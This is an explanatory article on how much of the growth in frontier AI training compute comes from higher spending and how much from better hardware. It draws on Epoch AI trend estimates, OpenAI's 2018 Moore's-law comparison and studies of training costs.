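# How much of the growth in frontier AI training compute is spending, and how much is technical improvement

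## Training compute, spending and rates of improvement

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computer chips perform to train an AI model. For the largest models, it has grown about four- to five-fold a year since the early 2010s, which multiplies it by a thousand in under five years. Part of this growth comes from higher spending, as developers buy more chips and run them for longer. Another part comes from better chips, which provide more computing per dollar. Researchers who study technological change have recorded how fast batteries, solar cells, integrated circuits and many other technologies improve each year, and some writers on AI have compared the growth of training compute with these rates. Whether that comparison is fair depends on how much of the growth comes from technical improvement rather than spending.

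### Training runs and why they grow

A current AI model is a neural network, a very long list of numbers called weights that together turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A training run sets the weights. Chips pass examples through the network, measure how far its output is from the desired one, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat. Nearly all of this work consists of additions and multiplications, each of which is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip can do in a second.

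AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, is a small example of this arithmetic. Its developers trained it for five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs, chips that do many simple calculations at once), each with a peak speed of 1.58 trillion FLOP/s. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) assumes the run achieved a third of that peak. Multiplying two chips by 1.58 trillion FLOP/s, 475,000 seconds (five and a half days) and 0.33 gives about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. OpenAI also counted the operations directly from the network's design and got 4.7 × 10¹⁷, so the estimate is accurate to within a few per cent in this case.

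According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred experts, the main stage of training a frontier model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, and a frontier run costs about $500 million in computing alone. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about a billion times as much as training AlexNet.

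Developers pay for more training compute because it lets them train a larger network on more examples, and the resulting models have been better. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release date and developer. Ten times the compute was associated with about 2.2 times the odds of success, which would raise a score of 50% to roughly 69%. Among the top-scoring models, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance.

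Compute matters much less below the frontier. Across all 809 models, it explained only 32% of the variation in scores, and among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold during the period. Such savings come from better algorithms and data, which a FLOP count leaves out because they can improve a model without changing the number of operations. The technical improvement relevant to growth in training compute is therefore improvement in the supply of operations, not in their use.

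### Spending times compute per dollar

Operations cost money, and one identity ties the two together:

compute bought = dollars spent × compute per dollar

Training compute is, by definition, spending multiplied by the compute each dollar buys. If a developer spends three times as much as last year and each dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute, the new run has 4.5 times the compute.

Growth factors multiply, which makes it awkward to say how much each part contributed. Spending rose by 200% and compute per dollar by 50%, yet compute rose by 350%. Logarithms remove the difficulty, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

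log rate of compute = log rate of spending + log rate of compute per dollar

The log rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. In the example, training compute has a log rate of 1.504, which is the sum of 1.099 for spending and 0.405 for compute per dollar. The log share of compute per dollar is therefore 0.405 / 1.504, or 27%, and the log share of spending is 73%.

Spending and compute per dollar must be measured in the same kind of dollars. If only compute per dollar is adjusted for inflation, inflation will be counted as growth in spending. Compute per dollar differs slightly from the price-performance of chips, which is the speed (FLOP/s) that a dollar of hardware buys. Compute per dollar is the number of operations a developer gets from that dollar, so it also depends on how long the chip stays in service and how much of its peak speed the software achieves. While those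 stay constant, the two measures grow at the same rate.

Published estimates come as growth factors, log rates or doubling times. The doubling time in years is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693) divided by the annual log rate.

| Growth factor per year | Log rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.49x | 0.40 | 1.7 years |
| 2x | 0.69 | 1 year |
| 4.4x | 1.48 | 5.6 months |
| 5x | 1.61 | 5.2 months |
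| 10x | 2.30 | 3.6 months |

Three of these rows are real estimates. The 4.4x is Epoch AI's figure for notable models since 2010. The other two come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026: 5x for frontier language models since 2020, and 1.49x for AI chip performance per dollar since 2023. A growth factor of 1.49x means 49% growth but a log rate of 0.40, and the gap between the percentage and the log rate widens quickly as growth gets faster.

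The same arithmetic gives a growth rate between any two models. Grok 4 used 1.06 billion times as much compute as AlexNet, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 20.8. Dividing by the 12.8 years between them gives a log rate of 1.63, or 5.1x a year. A trend drawn from two points is crude, but this one is close to the results of regressions on hundreds of models. Doubling times, unlike log rates, do not add. For the developer in the example above, spending doubles every 7.6 months and compute per dollar every 20.5 months, so compute doubles every 5.5 months.

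### Totals and ratios

Physicists distinguish extensive quantities, such as mass, from intensive ones, such as density. Two identical bricks together have twice the mass of one brick but the same density. The same distinction applies to anything people buy in quantity.

Suppose a haulage firm has ten trucks that carry 20 tonnes each, and within a year it buys ten more of the same model. Its capacity doubles from 200 tonnes to 400, a log growth rate of 0.69 per year, but the trucks have not improved. If a manufacturer instead released a truck that carried 5% more for the same price, the gain would be far smaller, but the truck itself would be better, and any firm could benefit whatever its budget.

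A good measure of improvement divides performance by a resource that people have to economise on: money, mass or volume. Battery performance, for instance, is measured in watt-hours per kilogram. If a firm replaces its trucks with ones twice as large at twice the price, the load per truck doubles but the load per dollar stays the same. Computing per chip has the same weakness as load per truck, since a chip can be faster because it is bigger and more expensive.

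In the spending identity, compute and dollars are extensive quantities, and compute per dollar is an intensive one. A developer can double its compute by spending twice as much, which leaves compute per dollar unchanged.

### OpenAI's comparison with Moore's law

In May 2018, OpenAI published the best-known comparison between the growth of training compute and a technology trend. It reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, compared with every two years under Moore's law. Compute had grown more than 300,000-fold, while Moore's law would have produced 7-fold growth. These figures are corrected from the original 3.5 months, 18 months and 12-fold, which are preserved in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*.

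Moore's law describes a regular increase in the number of components on a chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore projected that the number would double every year, and in 1975 he slowed the forecast to every two years (Computer History Museum, *1965*). People often use the term loosely to mean a doubling of computing performance.

OpenAI's numbers are mostly consistent. A 300,000-fold increase is 18.2 doublings, which take 5.2 years at 3.4 months each. That is close to the five years between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system at the top end of the comparison. Doubling every two years for 5.2 years gives a factor of 6. OpenAI's factor of 7 requires 5.6 years, about the time from AlexNet to the publication of the post, but the difference is too small to matter here.

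The figure for AlphaGo Zero is less certain. The 300,000-fold increase implies that the system used about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, but Epoch AI's database lists 6.5 × 10²⁰, about 250 times less. The most likely reason is that the two estimates count different things, since Epoch AI notes in a separate analysis that most of AlphaGo Zero's compute went into simulating games to generate training data. With the lower figure, the increase since AlexNet is about 1,400-fold. But the steep trend did not depend on this one system. Google's translation model GNMT, from September 2016, used roughly 14,000 times as much compute as AlexNet on either organisation's figures, an increase of 11x a year, although OpenAI's estimate for GNMT includes a rough multiplier of about 32 for extra training data.

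OpenAI fitted its trend to 15 systems. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) used 123 and found slower growth, with compute doubling about every six months since 2010, or 4x a year. They think OpenAI's small sample mixed two separate groups, ordinary models and a few very large ones that began to appear in late 2015. The current estimates of 4–5x a year, given above, have replaced OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time.

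The more lasting problem with the comparison is that Moore's law concerns components per chip, whereas OpenAI's trend concerns the total operations in a training run, across all its chips. OpenAI explained further down that custom hardware had helped, but the main cause was that researchers kept finding ways to spread one training run over more chips and were willing to pay for them. Most of the results it examined from 2012 to 2014 used between one and eight GPUs, and large-scale results from the next two years used 10 to 100.

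Training compute and compute per dollar had grown at similar rates for half a century, which helps explain why readers took them for the same sort of thing. OpenAI later added older systems to its analysis and found that training compute had doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012. Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 21 months for 1952 to 2010. Slow growth in budgets would explain these rates, because total compute is spending multiplied by compute per dollar, and when spending hardly grows, total compute rises at about the pace of compute per dollar. Neither study measured budgets in those decades, so this is an inference, but it fits the break around 2010–2012, when large spending on training began.

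*On AI and Compute*, a forum post from March 2019, calls the growth in training compute "AI Moore's Law". The writer recalls first expecting huge advances because the doubling time was more than five times shorter than that of Moore's Law. The writer then corrects that expectation, reporting that firms were investing more money and mostly not inventing better hardware.

That correction came from Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, who was early in splitting the trend. Carey took OpenAI's original doubling time of 3.5 months, a log rate of 2.38, and estimates that the cost of a unit of computing fell ten-fold every 4 to 12 years, a log rate of 0.58 to 0.19. Subtraction leaves 1.80 to 2.19 for spending. Cheaper computing thus had a log share of only 8–24%, and the cost of the largest experiments was growing ten-fold every 1.05 to 1.3 years. (Carey printed 1.1 to 1.4 years, through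 a slip that treats years per ten-fold increase as a yearly rate. The conclusion survives it.)

An improvement in compute per dollar benefits anyone who buys computing, whereas higher spending is an increase in an input. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, points out that in other fields people worry when research inputs rise rapidly. If computing power had grown faster than observers of AI realised, they had been overestimating both the return on each unit of it and how long the growth could last. Garfinkel allows that AI might be an exception, but wants to see an argument for treating it as one.

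If any part of the growth in training compute is comparable to a technology improvement rate, such as those for batteries and solar cells, the obvious candidate is compute per dollar. But spending is harder to rule out than the truck example suggests, because the amount of compute a developer could usefully buy for one model also depended on technical progress. A firm can always buy a second truck and use it, but a developer in 2013 could not have bought a hundred thousand GPUs and made them work on one model. According to OpenAI's history of the period, larger training runs had limited value before 2016 because adding chips brought diminishing returns, and new training methods, specialised hardware and faster connections between chips then raised the limit.

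## Measuring compute growth and splitting it into chips, speed and time

Growth rates for training compute come from fitting a line to estimates for individual models. Developers rarely publish the number of operations in a training run, so researchers estimate it from details such as the size of the network or the number of chips. The growth rate therefore depends on how accurate those estimates are and which models are included.

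### Estimating one model's compute

If a developer reveals the size of a language model and the amount of text in its training data, a simple rule gives the training compute. Researchers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each weight in the network (also called a parameter) takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many operations again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

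training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

OpenAI trained GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model released in May 2020, on about 300 billion tokens. The rule gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, and Epoch AI lists 3.1 × 10²³. Many newer models send each token through only part of the network, and the rule then counts only the parameters in that part. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for each of its 14.8 trillion training tokens. That comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the 3.4 × 10²⁴ in the database. Counting every parameter would give a figure about 18 times too high.

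When the design is secret but something is known about the hardware, researchers use a different product, the one OpenAI applied to AlexNet:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × training time × utilization

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data, analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 (March 2023) on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so 25,000 of them running at full speed for 95 days would perform 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which corresponds to 33% utilization. At 40%, another common assumption, the total would be 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The duration is uncertain by only about 5% either way, so most of the uncertainty comes from utilization.

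Some developers disclose neither a model's design nor the hardware used to train it. For several such models, Epoch AI has estimated training compute by comparing their benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is better known. This works only if models with similar scores used similar amounts of compute, which became a less safe assumption in late 2024.

Errors in compute estimates distort the measured growth rate only if they change over time. If every estimate were double the true value, the trend line would shift upwards but keep the same slope. Suppose instead that true growth is 4.5x a year, and the estimates are right at the start of the period but double the true value at the end. The measured growth would be about 4.8x a year over ten years, and about 5.4x a year over four. Trends over short recent periods are therefore less reliable, and developers have also disclosed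 the least about those periods.

### From estimates to a growth rate

Epoch AI plots the logarithm of each model's compute against its publication date and fits a straight line, whose slope is the log rate. For most of its estimates, it calculates a margin of error by bootstrapping. It draws a new sample of models at random from the original, allowing repeats, and refits the line, hundreds of times. The spread of the slopes shows how much the result depends on which models are in the sample, but it doesn't cover errors that push all the estimates in the same direction.

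In 2024, Epoch AI analysed models released up to May of that year and recommended "4–5x a year" as a summary of recent growth. The individual results varied more than that:

| Models | Period | Growth per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7–4.6x |
| Frontier models (top 10) | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9–5.7x |
| Frontier models (top 10) | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6–4.9x |
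| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4–12.2x |
| Top 10 language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1–7.3x |

A model counts as notable if it is highly cited, set a record on a recognised benchmark, is historically important or has many users. Training compute for notable language models grew about twice as fast as for the field as a whole because they started far behind. OpenAI's GPT-1 used 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in June 2018, while an image-recognition model published a month earlier had used 480 times as much. Two years later, GPT-3 used more training compute than any previous model of any kind in the database. That catch-up was a one-time effect, and growth for the top language models fell to 5.0x a year after mid-2020. A narrower sample can mislead even more. Epoch AI estimated growth of 10.9x a year from OpenAI's five flagship GPT models alone, but with an interval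 from 4.0x to 62.6x.

The estimate also depends on how frontier models are picked, and the type of rule matters more than the exact cutoff. Epoch AI counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten with the most compute at its release. Changing ten to any number between 5 and 20 keeps the growth rate since 2010 between 5.15x and 5.44x. Its previous rule, which admitted any model more than 0.76 standard deviations above the average for a two-year window (on a logarithmic scale), gives 3.7x on the same data. Epoch AI prefers the ranking because it is less sensitive to outliers and to small models.

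Frontier growth slowed around 2018, but the estimated size of the slowdown depends on whether AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are included. The database dates both to October 2017. Frontier growth after the slowdown was 4.2x a year without them and 3.3x with them, because two very high points just before the break raise the start of the later trend line and make it less steep. If the fit allows a sudden jump as well as a change of slope, growth is 4.8x without them and 4.4x with them. Epoch AI excluded the two systems because their simulated games made them atypical.

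That choice may matter less now, because neither AlphaGo model stands out from the rest of the top ten under the values currently in Epoch AI's database. AlphaGo Zero would have ranked fifth at its release and AlphaGo Master tenth, well below Google's translation model GNMT from a year earlier. Epoch AI's tentative explanation for the slowdown is that experiments before 2018 were small compared with the hardware already available, so developers could scale up quickly on modest clusters. Runs beyond about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters and better chips.

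As a check, Epoch AI extrapolated from GPT-3 to two later models. Growth of 4x a year predicts 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and 4 × 10²⁵ for December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra. Growth of 5x a year predicts 3 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI estimated that the two models used 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵, which fall between the predictions. This is partly hindsight, because the growth rates come from data that include those models. Someone fitting trends in June 2020 would have found growth of 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models, and would have had to choose which rate to use.

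Epoch AI's later figure for notable models since 2010 is 4.4x, but the regression on the same page, which uses 428 models, gives 4.7x (90% interval 4.3–5.2x). The headline figure and the table most likely date from different updates. Publication date accounts for 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute, and much of the rest comes from the variety of notable models. For example, PeptideBERT, a biology model from August 2023, used about one 400-millionth of GPT-4's compute.

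Epoch AI currently estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. The trend covers the five largest language models at any time, and Epoch AI calculates that their training compute has risen about 10,000-fold.

### Undisclosed runs and the models of 2026

Since 2024, the models trained with the most compute have often not been the best ones. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) traces this to a change in how developers train models. Previously, most training compute went into pre-training, in which a network learns to predict a vast body of text. Post-training, which then shapes how the model answers, typically took about a hundredth as much. Around September 2024, developers found ways to use far more post-training compute productively, by training models to reason through problems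 at length. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new techniques let a developer get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute.

OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than it used for GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's compute, which is growth of less than 1.6x a year, while the compute used in the largest runs kept growing 5x a year. A trend fitted to state-of-the-art models would therefore be much flatter than one fitted to the largest runs.

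The change also makes compute harder to estimate. A model with heavy post-training can match the scores of one that used far more compute, so estimates of its compute based on benchmarks will tend to be too high. It has also become less clear what counts as part of a training run. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, it is debatable whether the large model's compute should count towards the smaller one's total. There was much the same problem with AlphaGo Zero's simulated games.

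Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6, and OpenAI did. In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) cites a *New York Times* figure of nearly 10²⁷ operations for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. That is almost five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 and twice its estimate for Grok 4.

The hardware makes this figure plausible. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that the run used more than 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. Each can reach about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, so 100,000 of them at 40% utilization would take 116 days to perform 10²⁷ operations. Josh You of Epoch AI had given Transformer an estimate of at least 200,000 GPUs for a run of this size, based on the previous generation, which is less than half as fast.

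GPT-6 Astra lies below the trend of 4x to 5x growth a year. Starting from GPT-3, training compute would reach 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026 if it grew 4x a year, and 7.5 × 10²⁷ if it grew 5x. GPT-6 Astra used about half the first figure and an eighth of the second, which means growth of 3.6x a year since GPT-3. Grok 4, in July 2025, was still within the 4x to 5x range.

A single model below the line doesn't show that the trend has ended, since another developer may have trained something larger without disclosing it. Missing runs also tend to lower the measured trend, because smaller models take their places in the top five. But available hardware limits how large a hidden run could be. A run on the 5x line would have occupied all of Colossus 2, the largest data centre in Epoch AI's records, for nearly five months at 16-bit precision and 40% utilization. The 5x rate is well supported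 up to mid-2025. The limited evidence for 2026 suggests slower growth, perhaps 3–4x.

### Chips, speed and time

The hardware formula for a single run also provides a way to split the trend, because the log rates of its four factors add up to that of training compute. Epoch AI fitted separate trends to three of them, leaving out utilization, for frontier models since 2018:

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th–90th percentile | Log rate | Log share |
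|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 1.41x | 1.36–1.48x | 0.34 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50–1.91x | 0.52 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53x | 1.37–1.71x | 0.43 | 33% |
| The three multiplied | 3.65x | | 1.29 | |
| Measured training compute | 4.17x | 3.74–4.62x | 1.43 | |

The growth factors are medians from 500 bootstrap samples, and the ranges contain the middle 80% of the results. Each log share is the factor's logarithm divided by the sum of all three logarithms, so the share for speed per chip is 0.34 / 1.29, or about 27%. (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) More chips and longer runs together account for nearly three quarters of the growth. It is unclear which of the two contributed more, because their ranges overlap.

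The three medians multiply to 3.65x, but measured compute grew 4.17x. The two differ because each trend is fitted to a different set of models. A developer may announce its chips but not how long it ran them, or the reverse. If all the fits used the same models, the gap would disappear, because in this kind of regression the slope of a sum equals the sum of the slopes. Epoch AI tested this by taking only the models with all three numbers, multiplying the numbers for each model and fitting one trend to the products. This gave growth of 4.27x a year (3.58–4.93x), which is statistically indistinguishable from 4.17x.

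Missing data explain most of the gap, but they also make the shares uncertain. The unexplained part of measured growth is a log rate of 0.13. Dividing each factor's log rate by the sum of all three spreads this part among them in proportion. Speed per chip would account for 24% of measured growth if none of the unexplained part belonged to it, and 33% if all of it did.

Other choices in the analysis make little difference. Using the top 5 or top 15 models instead of the top 10 produced no statistically significant change, although chip numbers accounted for 48% of the growth in the top 5, instead of 40%. (The 40% differs slightly from the table because Epoch AI's own shares are medians across the bootstrap samples.) Starting in 2017 or 2019 also gave similar results, except that speed per chip grew faster from 2017 onwards, at 1.6x a year. Its share would then be 33% if the other two factors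 stayed as they are in the table. Epoch AI doesn't explain the difference, but a likely cause is Nvidia's V100, a GPU from 2017 with new circuits for multiplying matrices, the main operation in a neural network. The V100 was about six times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic as the chip it replaced, and an earlier starting point includes more of that increase.

Epoch AI left a fourth factor, utilization, out of the split because its trend was so weak and the sample so small. Utilization can rise when better software and faster connections leave chips waiting less often for data. Estimates for 22 models showed it growing 1.1x a year (90% interval 1.0x to 1.2x), which would account for 7% of the growth in compute (0–12%). It probably doesn't explain why the three factors multiply to 3.65x rather than 4.17x, even though including it would raise the product to 4.0x. For the models with complete data,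 chips, speed and time account for all the growth without it. Utilization also cannot exceed 100%, so it could at most triple from GPT-4's 33%.

### The growth of supercomputers

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) examines the same question for the machines instead of the models. It covers 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025, each with AI chips on a single campus and at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. It fits trends to the 57 systems that were among the world's top ten when they first ran, measuring each by the combined advertised peak speed of its chips.

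Performance grew 2.5x a year (90% interval 2.4–2.7x). The number of chips grew 1.6x a year (1.5–1.8x) and speed per chip also grew 1.6x (1.5–1.7x), so each accounted for about half the growth. The leading systems at either end of the period show the same pattern. In 2019 the leader was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with 27,648 V100s. In March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Colossus had 7.2 times as many chips as Summit, each about 7.9 times as fast, which made its performance 57 times as high.

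Chip speed has a much larger share here than the 27% in Epoch AI's split, mainly because a supercomputer's performance doesn't include training time. Without training time, the share of chip speed in Epoch AI's figures rises to 40%. The remaining difference comes from the speed trend, which is 1.41x a year in Epoch AI's figures and 1.6x here. Pilz and colleagues also found that their figure was higher than the 1.38x a year for the 16-bit speed of AI chips in general, and they suggest that leading systems mostly contain the fastest chips. Their coverage could matter too, since the dataset has only 10–20% of all AI supercomputer capacity and about half the systems behind the 25 largest training runs.

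To compare the machines with the runs, Pilz and colleagues then divided each large run's compute by its duration and an assumed utilization of 40%, which gives the peak speed the run needed. This requirement grew 3.4x a year, while the performance of the leading company-owned systems grew 3.0x, but the difference was not statistically significant. The length of runs also grew about 1.4x a year. Multiplying that by the 3.0x growth in performance gives 4.2x, the yearly rate at which frontier training compute had grown since 2018. The two datasets are therefore reasonably consistent.

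Throughout the period, the largest company systems had about ten times the performance that the largest known runs required. A developer could enlarge a run by using more of an existing machine, and for a while training compute could grow faster than construction. More recently, construction has sped up. Epoch AI's research listing, *AI scaling*, reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3x a year.

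Part of the speed gain comes from using less precise arithmetic. Chips can store numbers in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and they perform more operations per second with fewer bits. Developers have moved from 32 to 16 bits and partly to 8. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of company-owned systems grew 2.7x a year at 16-bit precision and 3.0x a year in each system's fastest format, so changing formats contributed about 1.1x a year. A FLOP count treats all these operations as equal, whatever their precision. The move to shorter formats is still a technical improvement, because designers had to build chips that handle them quickly and researchers had to find ways to train with them.

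### Why speed per chip is not speed per dollar

Growth in the number of chips and in training time can reasonably be attributed to spending. A longer run needs no new chips, but it keeps existing ones from other work, and run length cannot grow indefinitely. Growth in speed per chip is harder to attribute to technology alone, because chips differ in size and price.

The split between the number of chips and the speed of each depends on what counts as a chip. From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, training compute grew about 48-fold in three and a half years. OpenAI used roughly four times as many chips, each with eight times the peak speed, which leaves a factor of 1.5 for longer training and better utilization. Speed per chip then accounts for 54% of the growth on a log scale, twice its share in the trend since 2018. But a Blackwell GPU consists of two large pieces of silicon joined in one package,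 and an A100 has one. If each piece counted as a chip, the number of chips would have grown eight-fold and the speed of each four-fold, and the share of speed would drop to 36%, even though the machines and their price would be the same.

Newer chips also cost more. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of leading systems grew 1.9x a year while the number of chips grew 1.6x, so the cost per chip, including its share of the surrounding equipment, rose about 1.2x a year. A developer that replaced its old chips with the same number of new ones would get a faster system partly by paying more for it. That part of the gain should count as spending, so the 27% share is probably too high as a measure of how much more computing a dollar buys.

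## Splitting the same growth into spending and compute per dollar

The spending identity gives a second way to divide the growth in training compute, using how fast the cost of training runs has risen. This split counts higher chip prices as spending, and it doesn't depend on what counts as one chip. The cost is hard to estimate, because developers rarely publish it and a training run uses up only part of the value of its hardware.

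### The cost of one training run

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed estimates, combining Epoch AI's database of models with 142 historical prices for AI hardware. The leaked figures for GPT-4, 25,000 A100 GPUs running for about 95 days, can illustrate the method.

The calculation starts with the purchase price of an A100, which was about $15,000 in 2020. Each GPU also needs a server with ordinary processors, memory and connections to the neighbouring GPUs. Cottier and colleagues compared Nvidia's eight-GPU servers with eight separate GPUs and found that the server cost 1.66 times as much for the A100, and 1.64 times as much on average over three generations. Linking the servers to each other accounts for 19% of the final cost, which multiplies the price by a further 1.23. The full price is then about $30,600 per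 chip, or $770 million for 25,000 chips. Cottier and colleagues estimate $800 million.

OpenAI still had the chips after training GPT-4, so charging the whole purchase to one run would overstate its cost. The amortized cost charges the run only for the value the hardware loses while the run lasts. Chips lose value mainly because better ones come out, and Cottier and colleagues assume a loss of 28% a year, which they derive from past growth in GPU price-performance. The A100s had been available for about 21 months when training began in 2022, so each was worth 57% of its original price, or roughly $17,400. The rest of the calculation is one line:

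amortized hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chips × years of training × 0.32

The 0.32 is the log rate for a loss of 28% a year. Over 95 days, the chips lose about 8% of their remaining value, which comes to $36 million or $37 million for the whole cluster. For many models, we know only the product of chips and time, which is enough to use the formula.

Energy adds little to the cost of training. Cottier and colleagues multiply the servers' rated power by 75%, since GPUs seldom draw the maximum, and add 10% for cooling and power distribution in the most efficient data centres. At about 0.8 kilowatts per chip and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, GPT-4's training would have used about $3 million of electricity. This brings the total to about $40 million, the same as their published figure.

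GPT-4's amortized cost is thus only a twentieth of the price of its hardware, and other definitions give other figures. The *Report on frontier model training* puts GPT-4's cost at half a billion dollars, based largely on company-level evidence such as a leak that OpenAI spent over $400 million on compute and data in 2022. That total includes much besides one training run, so the half a billion and the $40 million amortized cost measure different things. A growth rate is meaningful only if every model's cost is defined the same way.

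Cottier and colleagues also made a broader estimate of development costs for four models, adding experiments, failed attempts and staff. They estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run, with a median of 2.2. Hardware made up 47–64% of the development cost, research staff 29–49% including equity, and energy 2–6%. Staff costs don't buy compute, so they don't belong in the split between spending and compute per dollar.

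Cottier and colleagues consider the estimates for individual models accurate only to within a factor of three or four for models trained on GPUs, and five for those trained on Google's TPUs. Meta's engineers recorded a cost of $2,500 an hour for training the language model OPT-175B, or $1.98 million in total, while the amortized method gives $700,000. As with estimates of compute, the growth rate would not change if every estimate were off by the same factor.

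The method also leaves out buildings, maintenance and interest on loans. These costs are large. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts servers at only 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre in 2026. As long as the omitted share stays about the same, leaving it out understates the cost of each run but doesn't affect the trend.

### Cost growth from 2016 to 2023

Cottier and colleagues applied the method to 41 frontier models published between October 2015 and December 2023, each in the top ten by training compute at its release. The cost grew 2.4x a year, with a 90% interval of 2.0x to 2.9x. On average, AI chips made up 44% of the cost, the rest of the servers 29%, the network between servers 17% and energy 9%. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) summarises an earlier version of the study, which used 45 models and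 also found growth of 2.4x a year.

Cloud rental prices, which are charged per chip-hour and cover servers, networking and power, provide a check on these estimates. At the rate for a three-year commitment, training costs for 36 frontier models grew 2.5x a year (2.1–3.1x). The rental costs were about twice as high on average as the costs based on chip depreciation, partly because cloud companies need a profit, but they grew at nearly the same rate. Changing the depreciation rate made no significant difference either. With faster depreciation, chips are worth less when training starts but lose more of that value during the run, and the two effects partly cancel.

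How Google's chips are priced matters more. Google has never sold its TPUs, so Cottier and colleagues estimated their production cost from likely manufacturing costs and the prices of GPUs with similar speed. Their estimate was roughly $5,000 per chip for every generation from 2015 to 2021. Over a similar period, the price of a leading Nvidia GPU rose from $5,699 for the P100 in 2016 to $15,000 for the A100 in 2020. The cost of the 22 models that don't rely on estimated TPU costs grew 3.0x a year (2.4–3.7x). The flat TPU estimates probably explain part of the difference, although the two samples also contain different developers. If Google's real costs per chip rose as Nvidia's prices did, 2.4x is too low.

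### Earlier estimates

Before this study, researchers had much less price data. Carey's 2018 split put spending's log share at 76–92%. Carey also estimated the cost of AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind's chief executive had said was trained on hardware worth up to $35 million that also served other projects. Renting the same computing from Google would also have cost about $35 million. Carey guessed that Google's internal cost was a tenth of the rental price, which gave roughly $3 million for the final run and $10 million with experiments. Two months earlier, OpenAI had put the hardware for the largest runs in the single-digit millions of dollars. Estimates for one system differed so much that nobody could measure a cost trend directly.

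Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) covers 124 systems from 2009 to 2022. Its main method estimates cost by dividing each system's training compute by the compute a dollar would have bought at the time. It assumes that GPU price-performance doubled every 2.5 years, that developers kept chips for two years, and that training achieved 35% utilization. A second method uses the actual GPUs behind 48 of the systems. Together, the two methods give cost growth of 0.49 orders of magnitude a year (90% interval 0.37–0.56), or 3.1x a year (2.3–3.6x).

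That figure cannot show how fast compute per dollar grew, because the main method assumes a rate of price-performance growth to calculate costs. Dividing compute growth by cost growth therefore largely returns the assumption. Epoch AI acknowledged this, noting that subtracting the price-performance trend from the compute trend gives a similar estimate of cost growth. The 2024 study is less circular because most of its cost growth comes from recorded prices and amounts of hardware, although it also uses a price-performance trend to depreciate the chips and estimate TPU costs.

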